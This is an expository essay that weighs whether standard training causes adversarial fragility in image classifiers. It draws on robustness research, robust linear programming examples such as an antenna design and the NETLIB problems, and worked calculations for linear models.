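# Does non-robust training cause adversarial fragility? The argument and the evidence

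## What training minimises, and the claim about noise

An image classifier is a function that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Training sets its many adjustable numbers, called weights, using examples that people have already labelled. The resulting classifiers label ordinary photographs very accurately, but most are fragile. Someone who knows the weights can compute a change to a photograph that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They constructed such an input for every image they tried on every network they studied.

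Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial fragility. One explanation is that training looks for weights that do well on a list of examples, without checking whether the answers stay correct when the inputs are disturbed. According to this argument, training therefore ends at weights whose answers do not stay correct. If this is right, a training method that included the check should fix the problem. However, "noise" has several meanings in this argument, and one step needs evidence that cannot be derived from the formula for the loss.

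### The training loss

Write θ for the weights and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th training example, an input together with its correct label. A loss function ℓ converts the model's answer into a penalty. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training loss is the average penalty over all N examples, and training looks for the weights that make it small:

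$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Gradient descent starts the search from random weights. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. It then moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. After many thousands of steps the loss stops falling. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all N, which takes much less computation. "Standard training" means minimising the training loss on unaltered examples by gradient descent or a variant of it.

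The designer wants a low penalty on new inputs from the same source and uses the training loss as a stand-in for it. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, measures how well the stand-in has worked.

### Measuring fragility

Any photograph can become any other if the changes are large enough, so a definition of fragility must limit their size. Two common measures of size are the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the Euclidean norm, which is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

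CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the limits. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual limit is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets an attacker change every number by up to 8, independently of the others. If one red value in a picture of a cat is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128. Even with every value changed this way, the picture still looks like the same cat. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, while two images of random static are typically about 22.6 apart.

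Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to the stated size. Nobody can check every perturbation, so evaluators run a collection of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this count is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a standardly trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255.

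Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines the robust radius of an input as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Zhao also distinguishes attacks on a finished model, including adversarial examples, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

### The robust objective

Having fixed a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ, a designer can write the demand for robustness into the objective:

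$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The outer part of the formula is the familiar search over weights. The inner part replaces each example's penalty with the largest penalty that any allowed perturbation can produce. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred their treatment on a version of this formula that averages over the whole source of data, not only the training sample. They trace such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The general method is called robust optimisation, and it chooses the solution whose worst result over a set of possible data is best. When applied to a model, it is called adversarial training, which in practice means training on attacked copies of the examples.

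The worst-case loss can never be smaller than the ordinary loss, because a perturbation of zero is always allowed. Weights that score well on the robust objective therefore score well on the ordinary one too. But a network can have an ordinary loss near zero and a very large worst-case loss, and the ordinary objective has the same value for it as for a network with the same ordinary loss and a small worst-case loss.

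### Four things that "noise" can mean

Noise in the inputs is the sense closest to adversarial examples. A trainer can add random static to each image before showing it to the network, and this too has an objective, with an average over perturbations where the robust objective has a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)\big]$$

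Label noise occurs when a training image is unchanged but its label is wrong, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A large network can fit even that example, which is called interpolation, and it may then misclassify unlabelled pictures very close to the mislabelled one.

A solution tolerates noise in the weights θ if the training loss stays low when all the weights shift slightly. It does not necessarily tolerate altered inputs as well, though the two kinds of tolerance can occur together. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) compares two classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider, one of them trained under a constraint. The constrained model's performance fell less when each particle's momentum was multiplied by a random factor, and its loss was also less sharply curved around the final weights. This is a correlation, and it concerns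 random changes to the inputs, so it does not show how either model would respond to a deliberate attack.

Finally, adversarial examples might exploit quirks of the particular training sample, since a different sample would have led to different weights. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each, and tested the second network on adversarial examples computed against the first. It misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly half, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the enlarged size. The first network misclassified all of these adversarial images, so the choice of training examples does seem to account for part of the effect, but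 it cannot account for all of it.

### Random noise and the worst case

The whole argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of input noise. Random noise is drawn by chance, independently of the model. A worst-case perturbation is the one, among all those within the size limit, that raises the model's loss most.

Networks respond very differently to random noise and adversarial perturbations. In the MNIST experiment, the first network made errors on 2% of the untouched test images and 2.2% of those with random noise. Perturbations of about the same average size, computed against that network, produced errors on 100%. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise about sixteen times as strong, which left the digits barely readable, and found that about half were still classified correctly. They describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around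 an image is unlikely to hit. RobustBench shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the standard network has zero accuracy under attack but 73.46% under common corruptions such as static, blur and fog.

The popular claim that training finds solutions which are not robust to noise is true of worst-case perturbations but mostly false of random noise of a comparable size. Random noise almost never produces a worst-case perturbation, so anyone who attributes adversarial examples to the absence of noise in training needs to explain why adding random noise would help against such perturbations.

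### The argument, premise by premise

Stated for worst-case perturbations, the argument has four premises.

1. The training loss depends on the model's answers at the training examples and nowhere else.
2. Many settings of the weights fit those examples, and some of these settings are robust.
3. Gradient descent ends at settings that are fragile.
4. A search over inputs finds the directions that training left unconstrained, and a small step in one of them changes the answer.

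The first premise follows from the formula. In practice, trainers also show the network shifted and mirrored copies of each image. This extends the set of examples a little, but Szegedy and colleagues remark that such copies are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. In the blog post *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, the educator Justin Skycak compares training to a series of exams on a tiny subject, with the network learning nothing outside the syllabus.

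This comparison does not fully explain the fragility. The training loss does not penalise errors on the test images either, yet the standard network classifies almost 95% of them correctly. Before 2013, researchers assumed that a network able to classify a new photograph of a cat could also classify an old one with invisible changes. The third premise must therefore explain why accuracy extends to new photographs but not to imperceptibly altered old ones.

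The second premise is that many settings of the weights fit the training data and that some of them are robust. The first part is not in doubt for a network with tens of millions of weights and 50,000 training images, but the second is harder to establish. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reports a common belief that robust networks exist for most tasks on which trained networks are vulnerable. A network on the RobustBench leaderboard partly supports this belief. It has the same architecture as the standard network and reaches 67.73% robust accuracy and 92.16% clean accuracy, after worst-case training with 20 million additional synthetic images. The architecture can therefore represent a much more robust solution, although this result doesn't show that it can represent a fully robust one, and the original training images may not be enough to find the more robust solution.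 Mądry and colleagues argue that a small network may be unable to represent a robust solution at all, because a boundary that avoids a whole box around every example is more complicated than one that only separates the examples.

The third premise is easy to support by observation, since standard training produced the network with 0.0% robust accuracy and this result is typical. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a stronger claim for networks with one hidden layer. Under assumptions on the data, an idealised gradient descent converges to fragile networks even where robust ones exist. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to reach some of the solutions that fit the data and not others, although the loss does not distinguish between them. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) provides related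 experimental evidence by comparing an image network's internal responses to clean and corrupted pictures over the course of training. In the early layers, the two sets of responses were most alike at an early stage. The paper's hypothesis is that standard training forms robust patterns and then fails to keep them as it converges on clean data. The corruptions were not worst-case perturbations, so the finding makes the premise only somewhat more plausible.

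The fourth premise describes an attack. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same calculus as the trainer to compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it, and repeats. No one disputes that such searches succeed, but the word "unconstrained" is disputed. On a rival view, the network learned these directions because they carry non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, the training data did constrain these directions, though in a way people dislike.

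### Three versions of the conclusion

How much follows depends on how many of the premises one needs.

The weak version is that the training objective does not reward robustness, so nobody should expect training to produce it. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) state this most clearly in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, where they call correct prediction under attack "completely orthogonal" to the problem that training solves. The weak version would be wrong if a low training loss by itself guaranteed a low worst-case loss nearby, as it does for some models. If a model's output can change only slowly with its input, the model cannot be confidently right at one point and wrong right beside it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet, an image network, could magnify a change in its input. The bounds run from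 2.75 to 11, and over eight layers they multiply to nearly 800,000. Bounds this loose do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but they do not rule them out either, so the weak version holds for networks of this kind.

According to the middle version, the optimiser ends at fragile solutions although robust ones were available. Two findings would count against it. The first is that no weights of the given architecture are both accurate and robust on the task. The second is that solutions found without gradient descent, for example by drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the data, are just as fragile. The fragility would then be due to the scarcity of robust solutions rather than to gradient descent.

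The strong version says that replacing the ordinary objective with the robust one removes the fragility. This does not follow from the other two versions, because an objective can omit something that no available method can supply. The strong version would be false if networks reached a low worst-case loss on their training examples but remained fragile on new ones however much data they had, or if accuracy and robustness conflicted on realistic tasks. The top entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Robust optimisation has therefore removed much of the fragility at this one size of perturbation, but a gap of about 20 points remains.

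### Davis's essay and the dispute behind it

Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), published on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument for readers outside the field and then tests it. Davis begins with overfitting, which the essay calls an obvious first guess. Gradient descent is not a sophisticated algorithm, and the first solution it finds will probably have quirks on inputs outside the training set, much as a hastily written program that passes its test suite will have bugs in cases the tests don't cover.

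Davis counters this guess by noting that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, and it seems unlikely that different hasty programs would share a bug. One reader replied that different people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug. The reply has some merit. Transfer between models is good evidence against chance as the cause, but much weaker evidence against a bias of the optimiser, because networks trained by the same method on similar data would be expected to share that bias. Nakkiran (2019) also constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and describes them as plain bugs in the classifier.

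On the other side, Davis cites an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of artificial data, points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network whose boundary between the classes had to be an ellipsoid. After training on a million points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, so the boundary cut through one sphere or the other and left adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. The network could have represented a perfect boundary, which is any sphere between the two, but the average loss was already so close to zero that moving to one would barely have reduced it.

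The essay takes its title from a 2018 dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, predicted "weird squiggles from gradient descent" in whatever it learned, meaning special inputs that look normal but break the intended labelling. He did not expect anyone to have removed them by the time they mattered. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the most reasonable guess was that classifying every perturbed image correctly just takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Yudkowsky thus accepted something like the middle version and rejected the strong one, which Christiano defended on the condition that the model was large enough and had enough data.

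Davis, who claims no expertise, leans towards Christiano, mainly because Guy Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks also change what people report seeing. This suggests that those networks rely on much the same things as human viewers. One commenter objected that adversarial training only patches symptoms, and that it requires a list of permitted attacks, which nobody could write down for a very capable adversary. Davis thinks adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, can remedy them. This view largely drops the strong version's claim that careless optimisation is to blame, but keeps much of the remedy it promises.

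## Optimal designs that fail when their data change slightly

Engineers ran into a similar failure before anyone studied it in neural networks. They used a computer to find the best possible design, but the design stopped working when some of its numbers changed in the fourth digit. In most of the cases below, ordinary arithmetic is enough to find where the fragility comes from.

Many optimal designs are found by solving linear programs. A linear program chooses values for variables to make one weighted sum of them as small as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits, called constraints. A factory might minimise its costs while using no more raw material than it has. The weights, or coefficients, are the problem's data, and they are often measurements or forecasts. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, notes that users traditionally ignore data errors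 of 0.1% or less and solve the problem as if the data were exact. The result is called the nominal solution.

### An antenna with ten weights

Nemirovski's example is a flat antenna, made up of a central disc and nine rings of equal area around it. Each of these ten elements radiates in its own pattern, Dⱼ(θ), which depends on the angle θ above the ground. The designer multiplies each pattern by a weight wⱼ, and the antenna's overall pattern is the sum. The aim is a beam that points straight up, so the target pattern D\* is zero at low angles and approaches 1 near the vertical. The design error is the largest gap between the two patterns at 240 angles:

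$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_{10}} \; \max_{1\le i\le 240} \; \Big|\, D^*(\theta_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j D_j(\theta_i) \Big|$$

This can be written as a linear program, and its best solution has an error of 0.0589. But the weights are settings of physical devices, which nobody can set perfectly. The lecture slides *Linear Optimization Problem, its Data and Structure* report 100 trials in which each weight was off by a random amount of up to 0.01%. The mean error was 5.67, several times the height of the beam, and the smallest was 1.28. The share of the energy going into the intended cone fell from 85.1% to an average of 16.4%. With weights off by up to 1%, the mean error was 506.5.

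This happens because the weights are very large. If weight j is off by a fraction ξⱼ, the pattern at angle θ changes by the sum of the ten products ξⱼwⱼDⱼ(θ). Since no ξⱼ exceeds 0.0001, the change is at most 0.0001 times the sum of the absolute values of the ten terms wⱼDⱼ(θ). One trial had an error of 14.04, so at some angle that sum must be at least 139,000. With their signs included, the terms add up to roughly 1 or less at every angle. The nominal design therefore consists of large positive and negative terms that almost exactly cancel, and a tiny relative error in any of them leaves a large remainder. The objective depends only on the total, so it doesn't penalize large terms.

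The robust version of the problem protects the design against errors of up to 1% by adding 1% of the combined size of the terms to the error at each angle. Its solution has a guaranteed error of 0.0815, so the combined size cannot exceed 8.15 at any angle. In simulations with 1% errors, the mean error was 0.078. With 10% errors, it rose only to 0.113.

### Ninety problems from a public library

One antenna does not show how common the problem is. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) looked for it in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a collection that developers use to test linear programming software.

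Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) describe in *Robust optimization* how they chose which coefficients to treat as uncertain. They treated all coefficients in equations as exact. In inequalities, they treated a coefficient as exact if it equals a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less, because a number such as 1 or 0.25 probably reflects the structure of the problem. A number such as 8.598819 is more likely to be a measurement. The rule is a guess, and some of the long decimals may be exact conversion factors. They then solved each problem, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

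In 13 of the 90 problems, some constraint failed by more than 50% of its required value. The failure exceeded 100% in six of those and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4. The other 77 problems stayed below 50%, so an exact optimum is not always fragile.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, print one constraint in full, number 372, which requires a certain weighted sum to be at least 23.387. Only eight of the variables in it are non-zero in the nominal solution:

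| Variable | Value in the solution | Coefficient | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₂₆ | 255.6 | −15.79081 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | 6,240.5 | −8.598819 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₂₈ | 3,624.6 | −1.88789 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₂₉ | 18.2 | −1.362417 | −24.8 |
| x₈₄₉ | 174,397.0 | −0.031883 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₇₀ | 14,250.0 | −1.712592 | −24,404.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | 25,910.0 | −0.401597 | −10,405.4 |
| x₈₈₀ | 104,958.3 | 1 | +104,958.3 |

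The negative contributions come to about −104,934.9, which leaves 23.4, exactly the required minimum. Now suppose that the seven long decimals are accurate only to 0.1%. In the worst case all seven negative terms grow by 0.1%, and the sum falls by 104.9, about 450% of the requirement. Random errors are less harmful, but not by much. In 1,000 random draws the constraint failed about half the time, and in 18% of draws it failed by more than 150%. (The figure of 210,000% must belong to another constraint, since changes of 0.01% can lower this sum by only about 10.5.)

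A robust solution avoids these failures with little loss in the objective. Ben-Tal and his co-authors report that protecting the NETLIB solutions against 0.1% errors in the data worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

### Why the optimum is exposed

The solution sits exactly on the limit set by constraint 372, so about half of all small errors break the constraint. This is normal in linear programming, because the search improves the objective until some constraint prevents further progress, and satisfying a constraint with room to spare does not improve the objective. Sitting on the limit makes failure likely, but the failure is severe because of the cancelling terms, which turn an error of one part in a thousand into a shortfall several times the requirement.

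Much safer solutions were available nearby. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, argue that practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. Solving the nominal problem normally gives a point on the edge of that set, where a small change in the data can be disastrous, while solving the robust problem gives a point well inside it.

Their own example is a cantilever arm, a framework of thin bars anchored at one end. The designer distributes a fixed amount of material among the bars so that the arm bends as little as possible under one specified force. They measured bending by compliance, the energy stored in the deformed arm, scaled so that the best design scores 1 under that force. When they applied a different force, only a tenth as strong, the compliance rose above 3,360. The designer had considered only the specified force, and so had no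 reason to use material to resist any other. A robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the original force, less than a quarter of one per cent worse than the best design, and at most 1.003 under any small force.

An engineer cannot always repair a nominal solution after the true data become known. In the software manual section *Robust linear Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the whole solution sometimes has to be reshaped.

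### The price of robustness

Making a design robust seems to worsen its performance very little in the NETLIB problems and the cantilever arm, but more in the antennas. The guaranteed error of the robust ten-element design is 38% higher than the nominal optimum, although nobody could have built the nominal design. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a 40-ring antenna that had to send as little signal as possible in unwanted directions. The nominal design kept the unwanted signal down to 0.018 on paper, but with errors of 0.1% in the weights it ranged from 97 to 536. A design that allowed for every combination of these errors had an unwanted signal of 0.110 on paper, about six times the nominal figure. A second design ignored combinations that would almost never arise by chance, which lowered the figure to 0.065. In simulations, both designs still performed well with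 errors of 2%.

How much performance a robust design gives up therefore depends on how much protection the designer demands. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) represents this choice with a single adjustable number, Γ. Its method guarantees that a constraint holds as long as no more than Γ of its coefficients take their worst values. The robust problem remains a linear program, and if the errors are independent and symmetric, the constraint will probably hold even when more than Γ coefficients change. In one example, a planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, and each item's weight is uncertain by 10%. Full protection lowered the load's value by 5.5%. Setting Γ to about 37 lowered it by only 1.54% and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 0.6%.

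This saving depends on the errors arising by chance. An attacker chooses the worst combination of errors on purpose, so the designer of a classifier cannot dismiss that combination as unlikely.

### How far the comparison with a classifier holds

Like these designs, a classifier has its numbers fixed before the disturbance arrives. The connection is closer for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Ben-Tal and colleagues treat the training points as uncertain data, each known only to lie within a distance ρ of its recorded position. A boundary that separates the recorded points may fail to separate the true ones if their positions differ by up to ρ. The boundary that tolerates the largest ρ is the maximum-margin classifier, which was a standard tool of machine learning long before adversarial examples were named.

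A linear program's objective does not reward satisfying a constraint with room to spare, and neural network training partly shares this problem. The usual classification loss does reward slack of a kind, because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. But confidence is a poor measure of distance from a wrong answer. For example, doubling a linear classifier's weights and bias makes it more confident about every correctly classified point without moving its boundary.

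Large cancelling terms are a less reliable guide. The antenna's errors were in its weights, whereas an adversarial perturbation is in the input. In a linear problem this makes no difference because, as Nemirovski explains, a 1% error in a variable has the same effect as a 1% error in the coefficients that multiply it. In a network with many layers, the two kinds of error are not so simply interchangeable. More importantly, random errors were enough to ruin the antenna, whereas random noise barely affected the digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Constraint 372 has only seven uncertain terms, so random errors often do a sizeable fraction of the worst possible damage. An image has thousands of pixel values, and random changes to them mostly average out, so although a network can also magnify small changes, it usually fails only when those changes reinforce one another.

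The optimiser also plays a different part in the failure. Linear-programming software finds the true optimum, and where that optimum is unique, every correct method returns the same fragile design. The antenna failed because the software used enormous weights to reduce the error by a last few hundredths, whereas the hasty programmer in Davis's essay stops at the first program that passes the tests. Gradient descent might well have stopped before reaching such weights, since moving towards them improves the fit so little. A large network has many solutions that fit the data, so the result depends on the method. The linear programs are therefore good evidence for the weak version of the claim, that an objective with no term for robustness need not produce a robust solution. They also show that a fragile optimum can have robust neighbours, as the middle version requires, but they cannot show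 which of a network's solutions gradient descent will reach.

Robust linear programs lose little of the optimal value, but this supports the strong version of the claim less than it seems to. For the antenna, the robust problem covers the errors that will occur in use. For a classifier, it covers perturbations of the training images, while an attacker perturbs new ones, so the protection still has to generalise. The NETLIB solutions became robust without more data, whereas the robust network in the RobustBench comparison was trained on millions of extra images and was still partly fragile.

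An engineer can also often say how accurate a measurement is, and in the lecture slides, whoever knows the application chooses the uncertainty set. Nobody has an exact description of the changes to a photograph that a person would overlook, so a limit such as 8/255 on the change in each pixel value is only a convenient substitute. Even with the set fixed, the computation is harder for a neural network. A robust linear program can be solved efficiently for most sets of practical interest, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that for some quadratic problems even a simple box of possible errors makes the robust version intractable. People training a large network search for the worst perturbation with an attack that may miss it, so they lack the guarantee that came with the antenna's 0.0815.

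## Linear models, where the fragility can be calculated

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a label according to the sign of the total. A short formula gives its worst-case perturbation, so no search is needed. A calculation can therefore show whether ordinary training ends at a fragile solution and whether noise would have prevented it.

### How far a small change can move the score

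Write the score as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, x the list of inputs and b a constant called the bias. The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate of δ can be anything from −ε to ε, so the attacker does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. Under the Euclidean norm, the best perturbation points along w itself. The largest possible changes in the score are

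$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

Zhao derives such formulas from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each way of measuring the perturbation with a way of measuring the weights, called its dual norm.

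Random noise moves the score much less than the worst-case change does. If a coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls by ε, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε‖w‖₂. If all n weights have the same magnitude, the worst case is √n times larger. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, that factor is about 55.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the first formula to argue that adversarial examples do not need an unusual cause. If the weights have average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs, n, even though no input changes by more than ε. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 on a scale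 from 0 to 1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this argument unconvincing because the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's effect need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. The objection holds for enlarged pictures, where most of the new pixels repeat their neighbours, but it fails if each additional input adds a little evidence of its own, as in the weak-features example below.

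### Worst-case training as a penalty on the weights

Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and the worst perturbation within the limit lowers it by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The robust objective for logistic regression is therefore

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big)$$

A term that grows with the weights replaces the inner maximum. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the corresponding formula for predicting a number, where the worst-case squared error is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)² and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The paper compares training on this error with Lasso, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. On records of 442 diabetes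 patients with ten variables each, worst-case training under the maximum norm gave almost the same weights as Lasso.

For some kinds of disturbance the match is exact. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) studies the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. An adversary can move the training examples by a total distance of at most c, divided among them in any way. If no flat boundary separates the two classes, the worst total loss equals the ordinary total loss plus c times the dual norm of w. This is because any boundary misclassifies at least one example, and moving that example by the full distance c can raise the loss by exactly this amount. No other division of the distance raises it more. The result is the objective of the support vector machine, which dates from 1992.

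The same three researchers proved a similar result for regression in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008). Here the adversary can change each feature separately, and the list of changes to feature i across all the examples can have length at most cᵢ. The worst-case error is then the ordinary error plus the sum of the terms cᵢ|wᵢ|. The ordinary error here is the length of the list of errors, which Lasso usually squares. The two versions have the same solutions once the size of the penalty is adjusted, a theorem restated in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

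Statisticians usually add such penalties to prevent overfitting, but these results mean that the penalties also reward some robustness. The weak version of the claim, that the objective never rewards robustness, therefore applies to the training loss without a penalty, not to every objective in common use.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty ε‖w‖₁, when placed inside the loss, stops mattering for examples with a large enough margin, whereas a penalty added outside the loss always applies. Scaling up all the weights can lower the ordinary loss without moving the boundary, but it also scales up ε‖w‖₁, so the loss that includes this penalty rises for any example that an attacker can already push over the boundary.

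### Random noise as a penalty on squared length

Suppose the trainer adds independent random noise ξ, with mean zero and variance σ², to every input of a linear regression. If the error on an example was r, it becomes r − w·ξ. Squaring this gives r² − 2r(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)². Averaged over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last is σ² times the squared length of w:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(y-w\cdot(x+\xi))^2\big] \;=\; (y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

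In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) proved a more general result that also covers neural networks. When the noise is small, training with it is equivalent to adding σ² times the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input to the training loss. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, and the formula holds for noise of any size.

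Training with random noise therefore gives some protection against an attacker. It shortens w, and the length of w determines how far a perturbation of a given Euclidean length can move the score. But when the perturbation is limited in the maximum norm, the largest change in the score depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large even for a short w if the weight is spread over thousands of inputs.

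### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which this difference decides the outcome. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean slightly on the label's side and a variance of 1. If that mean is 0.03y, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features also has a mean of 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean toward the wrong label, so it is right 99.87% of the time.

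An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. If each feature instead moves by 0.06 in a random direction, the average changes by about 0.0006, which adds roughly two errors per 100,000 inputs.

| Disturbance | Strong feature alone | Average of the weak features |
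|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.87% |
| Every input moves by 0.06 at random | 95% | 99.86% |
| Worst case, up to 0.06 on every input | 95% | 0.13% |
| Worst case, Euclidean length up to 1.5 | 0% | 93.3% |

With more weak features, each can be weaker. For d features, a mean of 3/√d keeps the accuracy at 99.87%, and shifting every feature by only slightly more than that makes the average wrong more often than right. This is how a large number of inputs can make a classifier more fragile, and why enlarging the digits did not make it more fragile. The limit on the attack's size matters here too. In the related model of *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), the limit has to change with the number of inputs at one particular rate. If it grows more slowly, the attack is too weak to matter, and if it grows faster, the attack can flip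 any label.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in their problem any classifier, linear or not, with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against perturbations of twice the weak features' mean. They also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 for 10,000 features, minimising the support vector machine's loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case version of that loss gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

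These results assume unlimited data and an exact optimum, so neither overfitting nor poor optimisation explains the fragility. The ordinary loss favours the weak features because they predict the label. This supports the weak version of the claim. It supports the strong version only with the qualification that robust training removes the fragility but lowers accuracy by nearly five points. The middle version requires a robust alternative, and the only one here is less accurate.

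### Why the kind of noise matters

An attacker must shift each of the 10,000 weak features by 0.03 to bring their average to zero, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. Bringing the strong feature to zero takes a change of 1 in a single coordinate. The classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore more robust than the one that averages the weak features under the maximum norm (1 against 0.03), but less robust under the Euclidean norm (1 against 3).

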